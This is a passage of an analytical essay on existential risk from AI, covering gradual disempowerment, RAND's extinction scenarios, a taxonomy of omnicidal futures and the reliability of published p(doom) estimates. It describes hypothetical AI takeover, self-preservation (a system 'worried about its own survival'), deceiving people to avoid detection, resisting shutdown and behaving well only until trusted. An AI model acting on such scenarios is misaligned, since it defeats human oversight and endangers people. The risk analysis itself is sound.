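That figure is still high by recent standards. Democracy Without Borders reports that only seven countries changed category in the EIU's ratings in 2025, and five of those became more democratic. Full democracies remained very stable. Other measures are more worrying. The V-Dem Institute counts nearly a quarter of the world's countries as becoming less democratic in 2025, including Italy and Britain, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"* (2026). That count is based on the direction of change, so it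 doesn't show how many democracies are likely to become authoritarian.

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), however, found that the 568 political scientists it surveyed in July saw a partial recovery in American democracy from its low points in Donald Trump's second term, though they still had serious concerns.

Snell, Mohamed and colleagues tried to measure which countries are most exposed. In *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, they scored 27 countries on five drivers, one of which includes a falling dependence on income tax. Denmark did best, with 86.2, and China worst, with 28.6. The ten best scores all belonged to liberal democracies, but this is weak evidence that democratic institutions offer protection, because the index is designed to give authoritarian states lower scores. The researchers present it as an early pilot, and New Zealand drops from 10th to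 19th if they combine the drivers differently.

Even an accurate forecast of backsliding would cover only part of the chain. In an authoritarian state, some people are still in charge.

### Fewer assumptions about AI, more about institutions

The takeover chains require an AI system with lasting aims that conflict with people's, and there is little evidence of such aims. Gradual disempowerment requires only systems that do the work their owners give them, and much of the industry is trying to build such systems. Evidence that models are obedient counts against a takeover but does little to weaken this chain. In the tax example, obedience makes things worse, because an obedient AI army wouldn't refuse an order.

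The argument has to assume much more about institutions, because voters, courts, owners and rival governments must all fail to correct the process over many years, even though some of them can see it happening and stand to lose from it. Critics suspect that the convincing versions rely on one of the other dangers. If AI systems take resources against their owners' wishes, the danger is misalignment. If they obey their owners, a few people may end up with nearly all the power. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes an ending like this, in which a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. Proponents reply that AI systems may serve institutions such as states and corporations, whose nominal leaders are already constrained by the need to keep them competitive.

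A permanent dictatorship by the owners of AI systems would still be a catastrophe, since humanity as a whole could no longer govern itself. But it would need different remedies from an AI takeover. Better alignment could reduce the danger of a takeover while increasing the danger of a dictatorship, if it made AI systems obey their owners more reliably.

### How permanent is permanent?

Sienicki and Sienicki consider a loss of control existential only if people permanently lose the means to change how they use AI. Depending on AI is not enough, since people also depend on electricity but can still change how they produce it.

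History gives little support for this link. Wikipedia's *Democratic backsliding* cites research finding that, between 1900 and 2023, more than half of all episodes in which countries became more autocratic were soon followed by a closely connected return towards democracy. Lasting autocracies have ended too, when rulers died, elites split, soldiers refused orders or foreign armies invaded.

To be permanent, a regime would also need a very low risk of being overturned each year. If that risk is a constant 2%, the regime has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the risk would have to be about 0.01% a year.

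The calculation changes if the risk of overthrow keeps falling. Suppose it is 2% a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The regime then has about a 67% chance of never being overturned, even though the risk never reaches zero. AI could plausibly cause such a decline by replacing soldiers who might refuse orders, detecting plots early and carrying on a ruler's policies after the ruler's death, though no government has yet used it in these ways. The decline would also have to occur everywhere, because one country that stayed free could help people elsewhere regain their freedom.

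## Could any of these chains end in human extinction?

Human extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover eventually. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, gives both figures in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Reducing today's population of roughly 8.2 billion to 5,000 would mean killing about 99.99994% of people. The harm would have to reach even those who know it is coming and are hiding from it.

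### RAND's three scenarios

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to disprove their own starting hypothesis, which was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They chose nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard these as existential risks, and asked whether an AI could use each one to kill everyone. They did not consider whether an AI would want to. They also did not count the collapse of society or the death of billions as extinction.

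The researchers concluded that nuclear war would not cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, it couldn't hit everyone directly or irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. This doesn't rule out an AI starting a nuclear war, and the researchers considered several ways it might, such as by feeding false technical data to the people who decide whether to launch.

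*Humanity could become extinct by 2100* (Williams, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* examined 17 threats and found two that could end humanity this century in the most extreme scenarios. These were a nuclear war that caused global famine and the use of AI to develop biological weapons, which Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) classes as malicious use. The commission considered both improbable. It may disagree with RAND about nuclear war less than it seems to, because the commission describes the worst possible outcome and Vermeer describes the most likely one.

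The RAND team could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause human extinction, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the attacker would have to find and kill them too.

The third scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that an amount of these gases weighing less than the plastic people make each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025), but adds that it is unclear what part AI would play.

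Dispersal protects people from threats that have to reach each group separately, but not from those that change the whole planet, so greenhouse gases look more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The earlier steps in the greenhouse gas chain are less plausible, though, because somebody would have to produce chemicals on an enormous scale without others working out why, then keep going while the planet warmed and governments looked for the cause.

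### What the AI would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of the following:

1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
4. the ability to keep working after the people who maintain it have died

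An AI would also need the second and third for most takeovers. The fourth is a much greater obstacle to extinction than to a takeover, because an AI that rules people can still use their labour. Robots could eventually remove this obstacle. RAND has since warned that a single software update might put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. But robots that can move around and carry things are still far from being able to run mines, power grids and chip factories without people.

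Current systems don't meet these conditions. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

The study's design limits what we can conclude from it. One good example would refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe an extinction scenario, but three failed attempts to find one can't confirm it, because a method the team didn't examine might work. The team mostly considered the methods one at a time, but acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them so that one reached the survivors of another. It also acknowledged that a surviving population large enough to recover could still die out in the next natural disaster, because it would be much more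 vulnerable than people are today. In all three scenarios, people are still running the world when the attack begins, so the AI has to hide from them.

### If an AI were already in charge

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, objected mainly to this starting point, arguing that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then kill the rest by any method, over any length of time.

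The example makes conquest look easier than it was. Germany had already invaded with a large army and was threatening to bomb Utrecht as well. Allied armies ended the occupation five years later, but if the whole world were conquered, no outside army would be left to free it.

The objection does answer part of RAND's case. An AI that governed the world wouldn't have to hide, could spend decades looking for isolated communities, and could build robots before it stopped relying on human workers. But it replaces RAND's question with another one:

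P(extinction by this route) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

We can learn little about either factor from RAND's counts of survivors. The first depends on the capabilities and defences involved in a takeover. The second depends heavily on the AI's goals, which Vermeer and his colleagues deliberately left out.

Unlimited time doesn't make extinction certain. If an AI in control had a constant 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the chance of extinction would be about 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99.9% over 10,000. But if the AI had no reason to kill anyone, the yearly chance could be close to zero or could keep falling. Taking control would remove one motive for killing people, since they could no longer switch the AI off. It might also remove a reason for keeping them alive, if robots did all the work. The objection therefore shows that extinction could follow much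 more easily from a takeover than from a direct attack, but not that extinction would follow.

### Five ways to kill almost everyone

People who hear that AI could cause extinction often ask how. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, respond with five stories, one for each answer to the question of who, if anyone, meant to kill. By omnicide they mean the killing of all or almost all humans, which is a looser test than RAND's. A scenario goes into the first class that fits it:

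- **Nobody intends to kill.** Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve.
- **A state intends to.** Governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line. Each response crosses another line, until the fighting becomes a world war.
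- **An institution intends to.** A robotics company fighting its own government releases a lethal disease and tries to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails.
- **Individuals intend to.** A group that wants humanity dead rehearses its attack in a simulated world until the plan works, then carries it out.
- **An AI intends to.** A social media system worried about its own survival obtains a copy of a more general AI. The two take power after a war, build an economy that doesn't need people, and eventually use the survivors as raw material.

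The five classes cover every possible case, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and any intent must belong to someone or something. The scheme can therefore help check whether a safety plan omits a whole kind of threat, but it is not evidence that any of the classes is likely.

The first three stories also conflict with Vermeer's conclusion that none of the extinction scenarios his RAND team studied could happen by accident. Nobody in Critch and Tsimerman's first story wants anyone dead, and in the other two, the state and the company want to defeat an enemy. Critch and Tsimerman count a scenario as intentional if somebody meant to kill some people and almost everyone died as a result, whereas RAND's first condition requires the aim of killing everyone.

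Most of the stories give little detail about how everyone would die, which is the question RAND examined, so they don't refute RAND. The drone war spreads until it has killed almost everybody, but Critch and Tsimerman don't explain how it reaches people in neutral countries or remote places. The terrorists solve their practical problems through rehearsals, but the story doesn't describe the solutions. In the company's case, "most humans" die, which could leave billions alive.

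The starvation story is better on this point, because machines that took over land everywhere would remove what people need to live and could keep doing so for as long as it took. But every country would still have to allow this while its own citizens went hungry, and the machines would have to defeat those who resisted. The story is therefore a continuation of gradual disempowerment and has the same weakest link, which is that every institution that might have stopped the process has to fail.

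Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they are concerned with killing. Even if women everywhere had only one child on average, the population would roughly halve each generation and take about 600 years to fall from 8 billion to 5,000. People would have that time to change course, unless they had lost the power to do so.

### Two probabilities that people confuse

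Sienicki and Sienicki's formula separates existential risk that passes through an acute catastrophe from other existential risk. The formula also works for extinction alone, in which case its first term becomes P(C) × P(X given C), where C is the catastrophe and X is extinction.

How worried someone should be about extinction from AI depends on both how likely they think a catastrophe is and how likely they think it would be to kill everyone. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 0.1% chance that it would kill everyone if it happened. That gives an extinction risk of 0.02%. Another person puts those chances at 1% and 10%, which gives an extinction risk of 0.1%. The second person thinks a catastrophe is much less likely but should think extinction is five times as likely.

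Different evidence bears on the two factors. Tests of hacking skill or biological knowledge can change an estimate of P(C). An estimate of P(X given C) depends on such things as how many people live on remote islands, how long food stocks would last and whether anyone would hunt the survivors. A run of alarming incidents could justify raising the estimate of P(C) tenfold while barely changing the estimate of P(X given C).

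These probabilities also depend on how catastrophe is defined. Suppose the second person, who put P(C) at 1% and P(X given C) at 10%, now also counts milder disasters, which have a 9% chance and could never cause extinction. Assuming for simplicity that the two kinds never occur together, P(C) rises to 10% and P(X given C) falls to 1%. The extinction risk is still 0.1%. Multiplying one author's probability of catastrophe by another's probability of extinction given catastrophe can therefore give a badly wrong answer, unless both authors use "catastrophe" for the same events.

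Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate two kinds of protection. Safeguards such as testing, restricted access and monitoring make a catastrophe less likely. Preservation and recovery determine what is still possible if those safeguards fail. Halving either P(C) or P(X given C) halves the first term, but only halving P(C) also reduces the chance of a catastrophe that people would survive. The two kinds of protection may depend on the same institutions. For instance, a government that had lost control of its communications could struggle both to stop an attack and to distribute food afterwards.

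Safeguards can also be adequate without improving as fast as AI does. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, and point out that a widening gap may still leave a safety margin, while a constant one may already be dangerous. They offer no scale for measuring the gap, so the concept helps organise questions but can't yet be used to warn of danger.

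### What survivors could rebuild

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. The population took well over a century to recover, but farming, trade and government continued. Such cases suggest that societies can survive enormous losses, although nobody was trying to kill the survivors of the plague. The historical record is also biased, because nobody would be here to study it if humans had gone extinct.

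Recovery from a few thousand people would take far longer. A population of 5,000 growing by 1% a year would reach 8 billion after about 1,400 years. At 0.1% a year, closer to the growth rate of farming societies before modern medicine, it would take about 14,000 years. Survivors would inherit books, tools and refined metal, but earlier generations would have used up much of the most accessible coal and oil.

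Whether survivors would recover depends on where they are and what they know how to do, as well as how many there are. If a disease killed 99.99% of people evenly everywhere, about 800,000 would survive worldwide, but a city of 10 million would have 1,000 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one. Many survivors would be alone, with little idea where to find anyone else. An untouched island with 5,000 people who already knew how to grow their food could have better prospects than a much larger number scattered across a continent.

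Sienicki and Sienicki place irreversible collapse between extinction and recovery. In such a collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a civilisation. They argue that a long failure to recover doesn't prove permanence, because anyone claiming permanence must also explain why recovery would remain impossible. Neither the arithmetic above nor the historical cases provide that explanation.

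Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment need separate estimates. Suppose that, after some catastrophe, humanity's chances of avoiding them are 99.9%, 95% and 90% respectively. The chance of avoiding all three is then between 84.9% and 90%, depending on how much the outcomes overlap. Multiplying the three figures gives 85.4%, but that is correct only if the outcomes are independent, which Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume.

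### If people are hard to kill but easier to rule

The obstacles that make extinction difficult offer much less protection against disempowerment. An AI, or a small group of people with obedient AI systems, could control the world's main governments and industries without reaching every island, and could leave human workers alive to maintain the machines. Even if the RAND study is right about all three of its scenarios, its findings offer little reassurance about a permanent loss of control.

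The two dangers also need different precautions. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, which would make extinction less likely whether or not AI was the cause. These measures would do little for people who were healthy and well fed but could no longer change who governed them. To prevent that, Sienicki and Sienicki's account suggests keeping real decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems in use, and institutions that can revise how people use those systems.

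Disempowerment could also lead to extinction later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a direct attack has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, that permanent disempowerment has a 5% chance of happening another way, and that whoever or whatever was in control would then have a 20% chance of eventually ending humanity, on purpose or through neglect. The second route would add one percentage point to the risk of extinction, ten times as much as the direct attack. The 20% would probably be much lower if the rulers were human, because they would also need a habitable environment.

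## How reliable are the published probabilities of catastrophe?

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A few people calculate theirs by splitting the route to catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying them. Most people, including nearly everyone who answers a survey, give a single overall judgement. Neither method has produced much agreement. In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, answers ranged from 0% to 100% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

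### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first circulated in 2021, gives the best-known step-by-step estimate. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and that can make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

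| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
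| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result, about 5%, subjective and "highly-unstable", and about a year later raised it to more than 10%.

Small changes to the premises can produce a revision of that size. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the overall probability to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could defend 40% for the third premise over 30% or 50%, yet differences that small across the five premises can change the result nearly sevenfold.

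Progress in AI since 2021 bears mainly on the first two premises, which concern whether people will build very powerful AI. If both were certain and the other estimates stayed the same, the product would be 9.9%, no more than double the 2021 figure. The other estimates might also change, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But most of the remaining disagreement is over premises 3 to 5, which concern what the systems will try to do and whether people can stop them.

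### Do the steps push the answer down?

Critics of this procedure say that a long list of steps produces a low probability however high the true risk is. Someone who won't go above 90% on any step will get at most 35% from ten steps and 12% from twenty. Nate Soares raised this worry when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, and suggested listing the things that must go right for humanity to survive instead. If survival requires five things that each have an 80% chance, the chance of disaster is 67%. Soares's own calculation used just three probabilities, 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

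Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened, so the criticism is about how people estimate them. One check is to calculate the probability of catastrophe from one list and the probability of survival from the other, since the two should add up to 100%. Someone who gets 5% for catastrophe and 33% for survival has to find out which estimates were careless. Carlsmith's list also covers only one family of routes to catastrophe, so a complete estimate of the risk from AI would have to include the others.

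Carlsmith's premises also show how easily people can forget to condition each step on the earlier ones. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, lists as a precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. If so, developers will find it harder to tell safe systems from unsafe ones, which supports premise 3, and unsafe systems will be more likely to behave well until people rely on them, which supports premise 4. Anyone who accepts premise 3 for this reason should also raise their estimate of premise 4.

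The effect can be very large. Imagine six links, each of which has either a 10% or a 90% chance, and suppose that someone considers the two values equally likely. The average for each link is 50%. If the links vary independently, the average chance of the whole chain is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If one underlying fact, such as how hard alignment is, makes all six high or all six low, the average is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

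The person's opinion of each link, taken alone, is the same in both cases.

### The average and the typical case

Alex Bates has used Carlsmith's model to make the related point that, under wide uncertainty, the average risk can be far above the typical risk. In the independent version of the example, the average risk is 1.6%, but the risk in the middle case, with three links at 90% and three at 10%, is only 0.07%. The average is higher mainly because one combination in 64 has all six links at 90%. That combination has a 53% chance of catastrophe and accounts for more than half of the average.

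On this view, we are probably in a world where the risk is small, but might be in one where it is very large, and the single published figure matches neither. People deciding how much to spend on protection need the average, because protection would matter in the rare dangerous cases, while the typical value is more useful for predicting what researchers will find. Forecasters combining the same estimates can therefore publish very different headline figures, depending on whether they report the mean or the median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5%, but the highest answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

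### What the surveys asked

That survey included 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 1,321 of them answered this version of the question. The previous year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an existential-risk tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, whose forecasts for democracy were relatively mild, also estimated the chance of mass death. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 experts on 24 risks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new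 survey of AI researchers in November.

| Who answered | What they estimated | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment caused by AI, with no date | 2023 | Median 5%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2022 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | The same | 2022 | Median 0.38%; three-quarters at 1% or less |
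| Leaders in AI safety and related fields | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | February 2026 | Median 25%; mean 34%; range 5% to 95% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | May–June 2026 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 272 AI experts | Outcomes such as over a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, 2025–2030 | Published 2026 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
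| AI researchers | Whether to slow or stop the most advanced AI development | Reported November 2026 | More than half in favour |

The last row is a preference, and we can't infer a probability from it. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% might want to slow down because the stakes are so high, and one who puts it at 30% might oppose slowing down because they expect a less careful rival would then take the lead.

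The other rows are less comparable than they look. The question at the summit did not mention AI, and one respondent attributed most of their estimate to events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The 25% is therefore not a median p(doom), though people could easily quote it as one.

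The estimates depend even more on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The institute's panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster 70%. For an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median expert said 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Some panellists thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before anything so deadly happened. In the study of 272 experts, a purely financial loss could count as catastrophic, so its figures above 10% are compatible with almost any view about the probability of extinction.

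### What named researchers have said

In September 2026, Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The claim changed as others repeated it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) combined the two sentences, so the headline can be read as the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support the figure, but gave the deadline as 2030 instead of 2036, a decade after Hubinger's post.

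Klainerman lists two higher estimates from the same weeks. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, but gave no date in the interview Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Spread evenly over the period, Williams's figure is about 33% a year, compared with about 1% a year for Hubinger's 10%. Williams's condition may explain some of that gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

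Christiano's April 2023 post *My views on "doom"* put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. His warning in September 2026 was less exact. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One reader might take "meaningful" to be 2% and another 40%. The warning also isn't a milder or stronger version of Hubinger's claim about everyone dying, because people could survive a loss of control.

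Published probabilities can differ because they assume different conditions, even if the underlying opinion is the same. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies develop AI at full speed, while another group, Samotsvety, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Someone who thought that full-speed development had a one-in-three chance of happening, and that there was no danger otherwise, could agree with both. The choice between these figures can matter a lot, as it does in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race between AI companies. In the model, companies that follow a common rule instead of racing cut the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if the starting figure is 75%, and by 21 points if it is 25%.

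### Wording and missing answers

Even carefully worded questions can produce contradictory answers. In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so most of this 69-year gap must come from how the questions were framed. The risk estimates were also inconsistent. Researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI gave a median of 5%, while a separate group asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, even though the second event is included in the first and so cannot be more likely.

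Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for a probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He was one of about 20,000 people the survey team invited, and he declined to answer.

About 14% of those invited took part, and half of the people who answered the risk question gave a probability of 5% or more. If none of the people who didn't answer would have said 5% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 7%. If all of them would have, it would be about 93%. Nobody thinks either extreme is true, but the large number of participants doesn't narrow the range. That would take information about the people who didn't answer.

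Katja Grace, who led the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its method look less robust than it is. She has run the survey repeatedly since 2016, which is an advantage. If the same kinds of people decline to take part each time, changes between rounds can be informative even when the estimates in any one round aren't. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 round added four conferences to the original two, but researchers from both groups gave similar answers, so the larger sample doesn't explain the change.

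The summit survey has a selection problem, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. One critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and had then highlighted memos by some of its most prominent proponents. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The survey is good evidence of what people in this field believe, which helps explain their priorities, but it is very weak evidence of how large the risk is.

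Published numbers can also influence later ones. In the 2022 tournament, the question's documentation mentioned two earlier estimates of around 10%, and one participant suspected that others had treated these as the "doomer" position and had not wanted to go higher. In a more extreme case, Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This close agreement is less impressive because the models did not reach their answers separately. They learned from overlapping collections of human writing that include the published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

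### Can any method justify a number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that all these figures are too unreliable to guide public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

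Another way to estimate a probability is to use a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any that people have seen hit Earth, because they know from thousands of small impacts how frequency falls with size, and they can use physics to calculate what size would cause a global disaster. Nobody has an equivalent law that connects small AI accidents to large ones.

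That leaves judgement, which might still deserve trust if the people exercising it had a good record. In the tournament, though, participants had months of discussion and were offered money for changing minds, but few changed theirs. Afterwards, the high estimates from AI experts were still at least 100 times the low estimates from superforecasters. The written explanations contained speculation that anybody might offer and hardly any quantitative models.

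Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary track records are not enough to identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score.

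This makes the problem look harder than it has to be. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. If all the questions also concern rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and ε = 1%, the better forecaster gains about ε/4 per question on average, with a variance of about ε/4. The number of questions needed is then roughly

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε/4) / (ε/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,100

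A forecasting site could host that many questions, but they would be about events such as bank failures, coups and floods, and someone who had learned to judge those well might still be badly wrong about AI. The lack of similar cases is therefore the stronger part of the argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor then give reasons why the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it means their list can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. The tournament participant, for instance, suspected a pressure that would push estimates down.

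Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers are still forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" or "likely" is also making a prediction, but people interpret these words so differently that nobody can hold the speaker to it.

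Hickman's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, the combined forecast on Metaculus gave a 34% chance of an invasion before 2023. It rose to 45% by late January and to 70% on February 11, while commentators were still confidently arguing both sides. Russia invaded on February 24. Readers could use the forecast to follow the evidence as it changed. This supports forecasting unusual events, but the question had a clear answer within weeks, and there had been many earlier invasions to learn from.

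Another of Hickman's examples shows a benefit that she didn't mention. One person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The same person gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers cannot all be right, because the path through the cyberattack alone contributes

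1% × 0.1% = 1 in 100,000

which is ten times the stated total. Someone who had said only that the risk was "tiny" and that such an attack would be "worrying" would never have found the mistake.

Hickman disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Hickman mostly defends stating probabilities as a way to think clearly and track changes of mind, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly object to governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions. A figure like 10% deserves less trust than a measured accident rate, but a policymaker who ignores it still has to act on some view of the risk, even if that only means preferring measures that would help at any plausible level of risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

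### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked, and many have predicted slower progress than occurred. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that began on April 20, 2026. At that time, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took human experts about an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours, but on May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for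 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Specialists in AI forecasting do not always do better. Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance to the amount by which research then sped up.

In 2025, an expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. The event the panel considered more likely than not has therefore happened, but surprisingly early. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, their forecast implied a chance of about 6% a year, and about 9% for the first year and a half. Events with a 9% chance are not rare, so this case alone is weak evidence about the panel's skill. Together with the other cases, it suggests that experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress.

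It also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to prefer the superforecasters' estimates if one has to use any. They argue that superforecasters, who are trained to combine evidence and avoid bias, have tended to predict better than specialists. On the mathematics medal, the superforecasters were less accurate than the AI experts. They also revised their views more when the institute repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040. Over nine months, their average rating rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while the experts' rose by 0.20. If superforecasters gave a low risk of extinction in 2022 partly because they expected slow progress, later progress has undermined that part of their reasoning.

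How much should faster progress raise an estimate of catastrophe? The institute's panel gives a rough way to work it out. Its median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Treating these as the only two possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a probability *w* should estimate

risk = 10% × w + 2% × (1 − w)

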